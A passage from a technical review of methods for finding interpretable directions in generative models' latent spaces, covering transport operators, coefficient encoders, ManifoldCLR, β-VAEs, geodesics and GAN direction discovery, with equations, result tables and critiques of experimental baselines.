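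4. It splits the local directions at each point into these sets. A gap in the eigenvalues shows how many factors there are.

On artificial manifolds, the method separated up to five factors without labels. The researchers then rendered two 3D models, a bunny and a dragon, in all poses and with light from all directions. The table gives the average angle, in radians, between the recovered and true sets of directions.

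| Input to GEOMANCER | Bunny | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True pose and lamp coordinates | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| The same, rotated | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| The same, with each coordinate rescaled at random | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a random linear map | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| An embedding computed only from the true neighbours | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Latent vectors of a β-VAE (a VAE with a stronger penalty) | 1.30 | 1.15 |
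| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The method is almost perfect when given correct distances. It does no better than chance after a random linear map, which keeps all the information but distorts distances, or when applied to pixels or learned latent vectors. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the open problem is to learn the right distances without supervision. An ImageNet classifier could supply distances for faces, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be accurate enough.

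GEOMANCER also can't separate properties that each vary along a single line, as the amount of smile and the darkness of hair presumably do. The combined space of such properties is flat, so an arrow carried around any loop returns unchanged, and every way of dividing the directions passes the test. The method could separate all changes of pose from all changes of lighting, but it would not find a separate direction for smiling.

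### What recurs when training starts again

If the objective leaves several answers open, the one that training finds may depend on the random starting weights. Training several times can show what stays the same. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) shows that latent coordinates and the straight-line distances between latent vectors change from run to run. The paper proves that distances and angles are reproducible if they are defined by differential geometry, which roughly means measuring how far the decoded output travels along a path. These distances need no labels, but they depend on how one measures differences between outputs. GEOMANCER's failure on pixels suggests that a distance can be reproducible without being the one that separates the factors.

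*Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, from October 2026, compares plain autoencoders trained from four random starts on each of several simulated airflow datasets. For thin airfoils, the researchers compared each two-dimensional latent space with a map of the two known physical parameters. The normalised error was between 0.16 and 0.35 after the best rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but at most 0.0032 after the best affine map. Every run had therefore learned the same arrangement, but stretched and slanted differently.

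The match was weaker for airfoils whose airflow separates from the surface. Even the best affine map to angle of attack and drag left errors of 0.30 to 0.37. A linear fit on the latent vectors explained only 13% to 29% of the variation in airfoil thickness, probably because thickness changes the flow much less than angle of attack does.

If this pattern holds for images, the axes of a latent space are largely accidental even when its overall arrangement is not. An affine map is also enough to defeat GEOMANCER. Transport operators should fare better in one respect. If a second run produces the latent vectors Bz instead of z, the operator Ψ corresponds to BΨB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues and produces the same images. A cyclic change stays cyclic. (If the second run also shifts the latent vectors, an operator that acts about the origin may have no counterpart.)

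The criteria for choosing between mixtures are less robust. The matrices [[0, −1], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [1, 0]] are orthogonal, meaning their entrywise products sum to zero, but if the first coordinate is twice as large in the second run, the sum becomes −3.75. A singular value decomposition could then return different operators in the two runs, even though both autoencoders represent the same data equally well.

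It is also hard to know which run to trust, because a low reconstruction loss is not a reliable guide. On the artificial data of Conde Mendes and colleagues, the linear autoencoder reconstructs new examples better than the nonlinear one but misses the second factor completely. A more direct test for operators would be to train the manifold autoencoder from several random starts, apply each operator to the same faces, and compare which attributes change. An operator that adds a smile in every run would be much better evidence about the data than one that does so in a single run. Connor and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unknown how many of their 40 face operators would reappear in other runs.

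## Where in the latent space a direction can be applied

An operator might suit only some examples, even if it reappeared in every training run. The matrix exponential can be applied to any latent vector with any coefficient, so the model doesn't limit where an operator is applied or how far. Connor and colleagues consider this a serious gap in earlier operator methods. Their paper's two main contributions are the rule for choosing pairs and a network that predicts a limit for each latent vector.

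### What counts as preserving identity

A change preserves identity if it leaves the class of the example as it was. In practice a classifier r has to decide this. For a latent vector z with class label y, moving along the operator Ψ by the coefficient c preserves identity if

r(expm(cΨ) z) = y

where r classifies either the moved latent vector or the image decoded from it. "Identity" therefore means membership of one of the classes that the classifier knows. Turning a 6 upside down changes its identity for a classifier of digits, but not for one that only separates digits from letters.

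Connor and colleagues measured identity in this sense along 4,000 paths in the latent space. Each path joined two images and continued past the second, and they used a classifier to check whether the decoded images still showed the original class. Between the two images, the operators and straight lines in three other autoencoders all preserved the class well. Beyond the second image, the operators preserved it more often than the straight lines did. The operators' curved paths therefore extend the usable range, but it is still limited.

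That range differs between examples. For the digit operator that deepens the lower curve, a range wide enough to change a 3 noticeably would make a 1 look like an 8. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (Miao, Rainforth and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, in which changing yellow to green turns a lemon into a lime but doesn't stop a leaf from being a leaf.

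To generate random variations, one needs a probability distribution for the coefficients. The usual choice is a Laplace distribution with the same scale s for every operator and every example:

p(c) = (1/2s) exp(−|c|/s)

The scale s is the average absolute value of a coefficient. A heavier L1 penalty in inference corresponds to a smaller s. Unlike an inferred coefficient, one drawn from the distribution is practically never zero, so every random variation applies all the operators at once. Each coefficient has a 5% chance of exceeding three times its scale. With ten operators, as on MNIST, about 40% of variations contain at least one coefficient that large.

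Researchers looking for symmetries in other kinds of data have also had to choose between one range and many. In *LieAugmenter*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025) learn matrix generators together with a prediction network, and draw every coefficient from one interval shared by all inputs. This seems reasonable for the motion of interacting bodies, one of their test cases, because physical laws hold whichever way the whole system is turned, but it would not work for the lemon. In *AtlasD*, Bhat, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that a search for global transformations can misrepresent symmetries that hold only locally, so they train separate predictors for local regions.

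Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026), in *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, let the directions themselves vary from place to place. At each point x they look for every direction v in which a set of measured quantities does not change to first order:

J(x)v = 0

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of each quantity's slope along each coordinate. They point out that holding a single quantity fixed rules out only one dimension of movement. In a latent space of 32 numbers, holding a smile score fixed would leave 31. This is more flexible than a fixed set of operators, but the equation describes only very small moves, so one still has to follow the directions from point to point to see where a longer path leads. Their experiments used synthetic functions, not images of faces or digits.

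### The coefficient encoder

Connor and colleagues keep one set of operators for the whole latent space and let only the scales vary. Their coefficient encoder is a network that takes a latent vector z and returns one positive scale h for each operator. They train it after the autoencoder and the operators are finished, and leave both unchanged. For each training example:

1. The coefficient encoder predicts the scales at z.
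2. The program draws a random number u between −½ and ½ for each operator and computes the coefficient c = −h · sign(u) · log(1 − 2|u|), which follows a Laplace distribution with scale h.
3. The operators move z by these coefficients.
4. A classifier, trained beforehand, assigns class probabilities to the result.
5. A gradient step adjusts the coefficient encoder to lower the loss.

In step 2, u = 0.25 gives c = 0.69h. For any given u, the coefficient c is proportional to the scale h, so the program can calculate how a slightly larger or smaller scale would have affected the classifier. The classifier works on decoded images for digits and directly on latent vectors for clothing, where the autoencoder's reconstructions are worse.

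The loss has two terms:

E = D(y ‖ r(ẑ)) + w · D(q ‖ p)

Here ẑ is the moved latent vector, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q is the distribution with the predicted scales, and p is a fixed Laplace prior with scale s. The weight w was 0.5 for both digits and clothing. Since each example is labelled with a single class, the first term is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. On its own, this term would drive every scale to zero, because an example that doesn't move can't change class. The second term prevents this by penalising scales that differ from s.

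Connor and colleagues derive this loss from a standard bound on the probability of the correct label:

log p(y | z) ≥ E_q[log p(y | c, z)] − D(q ‖ p)

The bound corresponds to w = 1. If q could take any shape, the best q would be the prior multiplied by the probability that the classifier still gives the right answer, rescaled to sum to one. Coefficients that cause misclassification would lose weight, and harmless ones would keep their relative weights. Strictly, the second term encourages a scale of s, although the researchers describe it as encouraging coefficients as large as possible. If an operator doesn't affect the classifier's output, the best scale is exactly s. A predicted scale close to s therefore means that variations of that typical size didn't harm classification, but it doesn't show what larger ones would do.

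### The penalty on small scales

For two Laplace distributions centred on zero, the divergence takes three lines to work out:

D(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(c) − log p(c)]

= E_q[log(s/h) − |c|/h + |c|/s]

= log(s/h) + h/s − 1

The last line follows because the average of |c| under q is h. The result is zero when h = s and positive otherwise. *An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss* (2019) and *Non-Normal Diffusion Models* (2024) derive a formula for Laplace distributions with different centres, which reduces to this one when the centres are the same.

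The appendix of Connor and colleagues' paper gives a different expression, log(h/s) + s/h − 1. This is the divergence in the opposite direction, D(p ‖ q), although the left-hand side of their equation is D(q ‖ p). The two differ most when h is small:

| Predicted scale h | log(s/h) + h/s − 1 | Expression in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| s/100 | 3.6 | 94.4 |
| s/10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| s/2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
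| s | 0 | 0 |
| 2s | 0.31 | 0.19 |

An example near a class boundary needs small scales. Suppose the classification loss for such an example is 5h/s, which grows in proportion to the scale. With w = 0.5, the correct divergence gives a best scale of 0.09s, while the expression in the appendix gives 0.27s, so random variations of that example would go about three times as far. The appendix's expression may be only a misprint, but if the training code uses it too, the learned scales near class boundaries are larger than the stated objective would give.

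Either version still has two restrictions. The first is that a Laplace distribution centred on zero allows equal movement both ways. One of Miao and colleagues' datasets consists of pictures of two video-game characters, upright or upside down, each turned by up to 45 degrees in either direction. A picture turned 30 degrees clockwise can turn only 15 degrees further clockwise, but 75 degrees anticlockwise, before it leaves that range. Their method, InstaAug, handles this by predicting a separate minimum and maximum angle for each input. It also replaces the fixed prior with a reward for diverse transformations, and adjusts the weight of that reward automatically during training. However, users have to specify the kinds of transformation themselves.

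The coefficient encoder also treats the operators as independent, although two changes that are each safe for an example may not be safe together. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023) criticises InstaAug for the same assumption. When ten operators act at once, independent scales can avoid an unsafe combination only if at least one of them is made smaller, even where each change would be safe on its own.

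Within these restrictions, Connor and colleagues plotted the learned scales for digits and clothing and found that each operator's scale was large in some regions of the latent space and small in others. On Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sandals had large scales for most operators, while coats and shirts had smaller ones. This is plausible, since a coat needs to change much less than a sandal to resemble another class. Because a classifier determines the scales, they also give some information about which changes don't affect its output.

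This stage uses class labels twice. The classifier learns from labelled training images, and the coefficient encoder uses each example's label as its target. The method is therefore no longer unsupervised once it includes the coefficient encoder.

### A test with ten examples per digit

Connor and colleagues tested the learned scales by using the operators to augment a small training set. They trained LeNet-5, a small standard network for recognising digits, on only 10 labelled images per digit so that MNIST would be difficult enough for augmentation to matter. At each training step, they drew images from this set and applied a random alteration. The table gives accuracy on the full test set over several trials.

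| Augmentation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% ± 3.4 |
| Modified RandAugment | 87.9% ± 3.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 80.4% ± 4.0 |
| Operators, fixed prior | 70.4% ± 1.7 |
| Operators, coefficient encoder | 93.6% ± 0.7 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard image operations. It requires colour images, so the researchers copied each grey digit into three colour channels, applied the operations, and kept one channel at random. Elastic distortion bends the image slightly in different places.

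Compared with no augmentation, the operators lowered the classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points with a fixed prior and raised it by 12 with the coefficient encoder. This is strong evidence that the range matters, but weaker evidence that no single range would work, because the researchers report only one result for the fixed prior. A fixed scale close to zero would leave the digits almost unchanged apart from some blur from the autoencoder, so accuracy should be roughly the 81.5% achieved without augmentation. The fixed scale they used was evidently too large. A fairer baseline would use the best fixed scale found by a search.

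The comparison with RandAugment is less fair. RandAugment used no labels, and the network trained with it saw only 100 labelled images. The winning network indirectly used information from thousands of labels, because the scales were determined by a classifier trained on labelled images from the MNIST training set, which has 50,000 images in the paper's split. The autoencoder and the operators also learned from the full training set, though without labels. Someone with only 100 labelled digits could not reproduce the 93.6% this way, because the scales depend on the larger labelled set, and anyone who had that set could train the network on all of it.

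Connor and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the other augmentations, their method uses supervision here, and they suggest extending it to settings with few or no labels. Training the classifier behind the coefficient encoder on the same 100 images would make the existing test more informative. So would letting RandAugment use the classifier trained on the full set, for instance to discard altered digits that have changed class.

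Still, the operators probably capture real variation in handwriting, since the gain over no augmentation would otherwise be hard to explain. Limiting their range can prevent harm, but it cannot by itself add variety that the 100 images lack. However, the experiment overstates how easy that variation is to use.

### Learning the ranges without class labels

*Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* introduces ManifoldCLR, a contrastive system that learns a range for each input without class labels. Its point pairs are two altered copies of one photograph, which the researchers make by cropping, flipping, changing colours and sometimes removing colour.

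Two small networks predict coefficients. The first takes the feature vectors z and z′ of both copies and predicts coefficients that move z to z′. The second, the prior network, takes only z and predicts a distribution for those coefficients. A divergence term penalises differences between the two predictions. Over many pairs, the prior network learns which coefficients typically connect a photograph like the input to its altered copies. It predicts a centre as well as a scale for each coefficient, so its ranges need not be symmetric about zero.

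The system then draws coefficients from the prior network's distribution, moves z by them, and compares the result with other photographs. In simplified form, the loss for this comparison is

L = −log [ e^(−a/τ) / (e^(−a/τ) + Σⱼ e^(−bⱼ/τ)) ]

Here a is the squared distance from the moved vector to z′, each bⱼ is its squared distance to a different photograph, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1 and one other photograph, the loss is 0.05 when a is 1 and b is 4. If a large coefficient moves the vector so far that a is 3 and b is 2, the loss rises to 1.3. The other photographs therefore serve the same purpose as the classifier does for the coefficient encoder. Fallah and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the learned ranges preserve identity.

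A linear classifier trained on the frozen network's output measures the quality of the features. The table gives its average accuracy over three runs on three datasets of small photographs. The last two rows show results with a projection head, an extra network placed between the features and the loss during training and then discarded.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
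| Contrastive learning alone | 88.6% | 84.5% | 36.3% |
| With straight-line mixtures of the two copies | 86.5% | 83.0% | 38.3% |
| ManifoldCLR | 88.9% | 85.0% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive learning, projection head | 89.0% | 86.7% | 39.7% |
| ManifoldCLR, projection head | 90.0% | 87.3% | 42.8% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, and training on TinyImageNet took about 24 hours instead of 9. Tests on TinyImageNet with parts of the system removed, all without a projection head, give a better idea of what the ranges contribute. Replacing the prior network with a fixed distribution lowered accuracy from 38.7% to 36.9%, which removes most of the gain over contrastive learning alone. Leaving the moved vectors out of the comparison gave 37.4%. Moving vectors by badly chosen amounts may therefore be worse than not moving them, as it was for digits, though the half-point difference over three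 runs could be chance. Without the term that trains the operators to connect the two copies, accuracy was 36.6%.

The researchers also tested directly whether identity was preserved. They moved feature vectors of validation images using random coefficients and applied the linear classifier to the results. Coefficients from the prior network preserved the class much more often than coefficients from a fixed distribution, and the difference grew with the complexity of the dataset. But the fixed distribution is an odd baseline. It has a centre of 0.05 and a scale of 0.01 for every operator, so more than 99% of its coefficients are positive, most are close to 0.05, and the combined change is nearly the same every time. A distribution centred on zero, with a tuned scale, would have been a harder test.

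Another experiment is close to the fairer version of the digit test. The researchers froze the features and trained a classifier with five labelled images per class, plus unlabelled images. When the classifier was confident about an unlabelled image, they used its prediction as the label for a moved version of that image. This improved accuracy over using the labelled images alone by 8.6% on CIFAR-10, 5.5% on STL-10 and 1.6% on TinyImageNet, averaged over 50 random choices of labelled images. Using confident predictions without the moved versions improved it by 4.0%, 0.3% and 1.3%, so the operators account for only part of the improvement, and very little of it on TinyImageNet. With 100 labels per class, the improvements fell to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.1%.

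No class label influences the ranges in this experiment, so it is better evidence than the 93.6% on digits. However, people chose the alterations that produce the pairs, so ManifoldCLR does not learn without transformation labels in the sense used for the face operators. Their choices can also make the ranges wrong. For example, two copies of a photograph of a lemon may differ slightly in hue, and training treats that difference as harmless even if it makes the lemon look more like a lime.

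ManifoldCLR has no decoder to turn a traversal into images, so the paper shows the dataset photograph whose feature vector is nearest to the moved one. In the paper's examples, this photograph usually shows the same kind of object, which supports the claim about identity. However, it doesn't show clearly what an operator changes, because the nearest photograph also differs in background, pose and other respects. This method can also hide failures, because a vector that has left the region of real images still has a nearest photograph, which will look natural. A decoder would probably produce a visibly damaged picture from such a vector.

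### A face operator that nearly returns to its start

Connor and colleagues report coefficient encoders for digits and clothing but not for faces, where each photograph has many attributes and no single class. No classifier therefore limits the coefficient ranges in their face traversals. With the hairline operator, for example, large positive and large negative coefficients both turn a woman into much the same man. They observe that many of their operators follow nearly closed paths, which seem to involve a change of gender, although they trained only on perceptual neighbours and supplied no examples of a cycle.

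A rotation in a plane has the same pattern. Starting from (1, 0), half a turn in either direction leads to (−1, 0), so the two ends of the traversal meet at the point of the circle farthest from the start. The vector keeps its length, but its coordinates in that plane are now the negatives of their starting values, and any feature of the face that depends on them may have changed. A real operator rotates the vector in several planes of the 32-dimensional space at once, so this is only a rough model, but it explains how eigenvalues with almost no real part can keep a path bounded without keeping the face recognisable.

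Long traversals of this kind are easy to misread. Somebody who saw only the middle pictures would call the operator "fringe", and one who saw only the start and one end might call it "gender". In the positive direction, the forehead first gets higher and then disappears behind a new fringe, so a larger coefficient can mean more hair or less. The coefficient therefore does not measure an amount of fringe, nor does it measure an amount of gender. Anyone who names a direction should also give its range, preferably relative to the coefficients that typically connect two neighbouring faces.

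One could train a coefficient encoder for faces with an attribute as the class label. The encoder should restrict the hairline operator to the middle of its path if the label is apparent gender. If the label is instead whether the face has a fringe, the encoder would hardly let the same operator move a borderline face.

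## Other label-free ways to find directions

Transport operators require pairs of similar examples, a slow search for coefficients and, to limit their range, a classifier. Several other methods find directions of variation without transformation labels, and most avoid at least one of these requirements. They differ in the shape of their paths through latent space and in how training selects directions.

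### One axis per factor: the β-VAE

The simplest alternative uses the latent coordinates themselves as directions. A β-VAE is a VAE with a heavier penalty for departing from the prior. For each input x it minimises

L = E[−log p(x | z)] + β · D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction error, and D is the VAE's usual divergence between the encoder's Gaussian q and the prior p. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and larger in a β-VAE. After training, each latent axis serves as a direction. Moving by c along axis k gives z(c) = z + c·eₖ, where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere.

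A heavier penalty can align the axes with separate factors because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. The lowest average penalty for a coordinate whose signal variance is s times its noise variance is ½ log(1 + s). If good reconstruction needs a ratio of 99 for one factor and 3 for another, the penalties total 3.00 when each factor has its own axis. If the factors lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both coordinates have to be precise enough for the factor that needs the higher ratio, and the total rises to 3.95.

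But if both factors need the same precision, the loss is the same however the latent axes are rotated. The β-VAE therefore relies on some factors mattering more than others for reconstruction. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that some extra assumption of this kind is necessary. Raising β also makes the latent vectors noisier, which blurs the images. An axis is a straight line, so it cannot follow a change that returns to its start.

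### Tangent planes: the contractive autoencoder

A contractive autoencoder penalises the encoder for reacting to small changes in the input:

L = ‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖J(x)‖²

Here J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of its squared slopes. The penalty pushes every slope towards zero. The reconstruction term resists this only for changes that occur in the data, because the decoder has to tell those images apart. The encoder therefore stays sensitive to natural changes and becomes insensitive to the rest. (It could also cheat by shrinking all its latent vectors while the decoder enlarges them again, unless the designer restricts the decoder, for example by making it share the encoder's weights.)

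The singular value decomposition of the encoder's Jacobian, J(x) = USVᵀ, gives the natural changes to an image x. The columns of V with the largest singular values are the pixel changes that most affect the encoder's output. They span an estimate of the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the data manifold at x. The matching columns of U are the corresponding directions in the latent space.

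This method needs no pairs, but the plane is accurate only close to x, as the straight path on the concentric rings showed. Recomputing the plane after every small step would let the path curve, but two singular values can cross, and the direction that ranked first then ranks second. The first tangent direction may also be a turn of the head at one face and a change of lighting at another, so a name given to a direction at one face does not apply to others. An operator is the same matrix everywhere, so one can at least test whether it has the same effect on every face.

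### The 2021 comparison

Connor and colleagues compared traversals of three of their operators on faces with traversals from both a β-VAE and a contractive autoencoder. The comparison consists of example pictures. The operators and the β-VAE produced several similar changes that a person could name, and the operators' images were sharper. The sharpness probably has little to do with curved paths, since a β-VAE sacrifices reconstruction quality by design and a straight path in a sharper autoencoder would also give sharper images.

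The test of identity along 4,000 paths, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, is more informative about the paths themselves. To extend a path beyond its second image, the researchers took the coefficients c\* inferred between its two latent vectors, z₀ and z₁, and multiplied them all by t:

z(t) = expm(t(c₁\*Ψ₁ + … + c_M\*Ψ_M)) z₀

The operators were compared with the β-VAE, the contractive autoencoder and the plain autoencoder before fine-tuning. These three methods all used a straight path, z(t) = z₀ + t(z₁ − z₀). The operators preserved the class better only beyond the second image, where t > 1. Accuracy was lower on clothing images, which the researchers attribute to a harder dataset and to their autoencoder's blurrier images.

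Simple geometry would produce this pattern. Suppose that the data lie at length 1 in the latent space, and that z₀ and z₁ are two latent vectors of that length, 60 degrees apart. Along the straight line z₀ + t(z₁ − z₀), the length is 0.87 at the midpoint, which is close to 1, but it grows to 1.73 at t = 2 and 2.65 at t = 3. An operator that rotates z₀ to z₁ keeps the length at 1 for every t.

The result is good evidence that the whole system extends paths better than a straight line does in a competing model's latent space. It is weaker evidence that the curved paths themselves help, because the latent spaces also differ. Testing a straight line in the manifold autoencoder's own fine-tuned space would have separated the two effects. Connor and Rozell ran that control on rotated digits, the most favourable case for a curved path. The comparison also left out the best-known competing method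 that follows curves.

### Shortest paths under the decoder's metric

That rival, the geodesic approach, starts from the observation that distances in a latent space are arbitrary. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, measure instead how much the decoded output changes. For a very small move Δz, the output of the decoder g changes by JΔz, where J is now the decoder's Jacobian, and the squared size of this change is

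‖g(z + Δz) − g(z)‖² ≈ Δzᵀ(JᵀJ)Δz

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pull-back metric, because it carries distances between outputs back into the latent space. Adding up the small distances along a path γ gives its length:

Length = ∫ ‖J(γ(t)) γ′(t)‖ dt

The shortest path between two points, called a geodesic, generally looks curved in the latent space. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019) points out that its length does not depend on how training stretched that space.

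A short path could still cut through a region without data. A VAE's decoder can have a second output σ, its uncertainty about each pixel, which contributes a term of its own:

M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

Here J_μ is the Jacobian of the average output and J_σ that of the uncertainty. If uncertainty rises steeply away from the data, paths across gaps in the data become longer. Between opposite points on a ring of radius 1, the straight line has length 2 and the path around the ring has length 3.14, so going around is shorter once distances inside the ring are multiplied by more than 1.57. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that ordinary networks estimate uncertainty poorly where they have no data, sometimes high and sometimes low. They replaced the part of the decoder that estimates uncertainty with one whose estimate grows with distance from the data. Clustering MNIST digits with the new distance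 instead of the straight-line one raised the F-measure, a standard score for agreement with the true classes, from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

It is less clear how much this matters for faces. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on CelebA and on photographs of house numbers, so straight lines lay close to geodesics. The paper notes that this result covers only one kind of network and two datasets. The result agrees with the 2021 comparison, in which every method did well between the end points, and suggests that a curved path is worth computing mainly over long distances.

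Finding a geodesic takes an optimisation for every pair of points. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) represents the path with a small neural network and adjusts its weights to shorten the path while both ends stay fixed. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, use a chain of K + 1 points, which behaves like K springs joined end to end. They minimise the energy

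E = K Σₖ ‖zₖ − zₖ₋₁‖²

under the condition that every point stays on the latent manifold, meaning the part of the latent space that encoded data occupy. To enforce this, they train a network to move noisy latent vectors back to where the data lie, and require that it leave the points of the chain nearly unmoved. For a quarter turn around a ring of radius 1, three springs have an energy of 2.41, and the exact curve has 2.47. Without the condition, the springs would pull straight and the energy would drop to 2. The same framework accepts other measures of distance, including the pull-back metric, and works with an existing autoencoder.

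Hartwig and colleagues can also extend a path beyond its end. Given two neighbouring points, they look for a third that would balance the spring forces on the middle one, then repeat. This is a numerical version of the Riemannian exponential map, which continues "straight ahead" on a curved surface. Unlike the matrix exponential, it needs no matrix Ψ. Small errors in direction grow exponentially, especially where the surface is saddle-shaped, so long extensions are unreliable. Even so, this would have been a stronger baseline in the 2021 test than a straight line.

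Geodesics do not provide a direction shared across faces. Each one connects a particular pair of points, or starts at one point with a particular velocity, and the method does not identify which velocity at another face would make the same change. The velocity can be carried across the manifold to the other face, but on a curved surface the result depends on the route, as in the earlier example of the arrow carried around the globe.

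How meaningful a geodesic is also depends on how distance between outputs is measured. *Latent Space Oddity* uses pixel distance. *Optimal Latent Transport* (Roy and Hauberg, 2022) instead pulls back the Wasserstein metric between the decoder's output distributions, and reports proof-of-concept experiments. One could also measure distance in a classifier's features, in the spirit of the perceptual rule. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial changes, which alter the features greatly but are barely noticeable to a person, and that paths optimised under such a metric often exploit this weakness. The perceptual rule is less exposed to this problem because it only chooses among real photographs, rather than optimising new images against the classifier.

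*Curveball Steering: The Right Direction to Steer Isn't Always Linear* (2026) builds on geodesics. It averages the pull-back metrics of several decoders to allow for uncertainty, then minimises the energy of a path between fixed end points.

### Directions that a second network can recognise

A different approach gives up on distances and asks only that directions be easy to tell apart. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, developed it for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator G, which turns latent vectors into images as a decoder does, but no encoder. The latent vectors come from a standard Gaussian. The method leaves the generator unchanged and learns K straight directions a₁, …, a_K:

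1. Draw a latent vector z, a direction k, and an amount ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the images G(z) and G(z + ε·aₖ).
3. Give both images to a second network, the reconstructor, which predicts k and ε.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions together to improve the predictions.

The loss is the classification error for k plus a quarter of the absolute error for ε. Without the second term, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which made them easy to recognise but useless. The researchers fixed the length of each aₖ for a similar reason, because the directions otherwise kept growing.

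The generator produces the pairs, so no one has to supply them. The method works with any pretrained generative model that has a latent space. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses the method because it does not force the directions to be orthogonal. In an autoencoder, one could start from encoded examples instead of random vectors.

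The weak point is the assumption that each easily recognised direction changes only one factor. In the earlier example of a smile, S, and a turn of the head, T, a reconstructor can distinguish the mixtures S + T and S − T just as well as it can distinguish S and T, so ease of recognition is no reason to prefer the separate directions.

The results partly support this. Eleven raters with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged whether each direction made one consistent, easily interpreted change. The table lists their judgments below the reconstructor's accuracy. For the curved directions in *WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021), which the raters did not see, the table gives only the accuracy.

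| | MNIST | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random directions | 46% | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy, coordinate axes | 48% | 89% | 82% | 66% |
| Accuracy, learned straight directions | 88% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, learned curved directions | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Judged interpretable, random directions | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Judged interpretable, coordinate axes | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
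| Judged interpretable, learned straight directions | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

On digits, training greatly improved both the reconstructor's accuracy and the raters' acceptance of the directions. On celebrity faces, it raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, but the raters accepted about as many random directions as learned ones. On anime faces, the reconstructor could identify 85% of the changes from random directions, though the raters could interpret none of those directions. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people can interpret a direction.

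Raters accepted a larger share of the ImageNet generator's directions when more were learned, 30% with 15 directions and 69% with 120. Voynov and Babenko argue that a few directions are so easy to tell apart that training doesn't force them to separate factors. They also found an unexpected direction that removes the background and leaves the object in place. They used it to produce training data for a network that finds the main object in a photograph, and the results were competitive with other methods that used only class labels. When exploring an unfamiliar model, a few such discoveries may be more useful than a high acceptance rate.

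Tzelepis and colleagues keep the same training game but let the direction depend on the position. Each direction has its own function, a weighted sum of N Gaussian bumps with centres sᵢ, weights αᵢ and widths set by γᵢ:

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Each step moves z uphill on f by ε∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖. The bumps in f come in pairs with opposite weights. When γ is very small, the slope between the two bumps in a pair is nearly constant and the path is straight, so straight directions are a special case that training could produce.

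On celebrity faces, the curved paths made larger changes than straight ones of the same length. The curved path most closely related to turning the head covered 44 degrees, compared with 19 for Voynov and Babenko's directions and 18 for GANSpace, a method based on principal component analysis. The difference was small for smiles (0.37 against 0.28 on a classifier's scale), and for the skin-colour attribute the curved path covered less (0.06 against 0.16). The head-turning path correlated more strongly with a face-recognition score of identity than with the turn itself, so its larger range did not mean that it isolated the turn.

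Because f always increases along these curved paths, they can never return to their starting point. The method therefore can't produce a full rotation of a digit, though it can produce a smile or a quarter turn. Operators can generate both closed and open paths.

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) computes a separate set of directions at each latent point of a GAN. Following these directions step by step along a curve rarely made the image collapse, even over distances where following directions shared by the whole space often did. This is further evidence that curvature matters most for long paths. *ContraCLIP* (2022) uses Gaussian bumps like those of *WarpedGANSpace*, but trains each path to match the difference between two contrasting sentences. The user then knows what change each path is meant to make, but has to think of it in advance.

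### Symmetries learned as operators

Work on symmetry discovery uses the same matrix generators as transport operators but learns them from a different source. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. For a function f, a matrix A generates a symmetry if the value of f stays constant along the path expm(cA)x, which requires

∇f(x)ᵀAx = 0 for every x

For example, the function f(x, y) = x² + 4y² is constant on ellipses, and its gradient is (2x, 8y). The matrix A = [[0, −2], [½, 0]] gives the velocity (−2y, x/2). The dot product of the gradient and the velocity is −4xy + 4xy = 0, so A moves points along the ellipses. This condition is linear in the entries of A, so once the gradients of f are known at enough points, A can be found by solving linear equations, without alternating between coefficients and operators.

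In practice, f is known only from scattered, noisy values. Karjol and colleagues (October 2026) keep the exact algebra for the last step and train a network only for the part that scarce data makes less accurate. They test this on families of artificial functions, including a simulated magnetic energy with known symmetries. With 32 noisy measurements, their learned calibration found the right number of independent symmetries in 95% of cases, compared with 20% for fitting each function separately. With 1,024 clean measurements, both methods were right every time.

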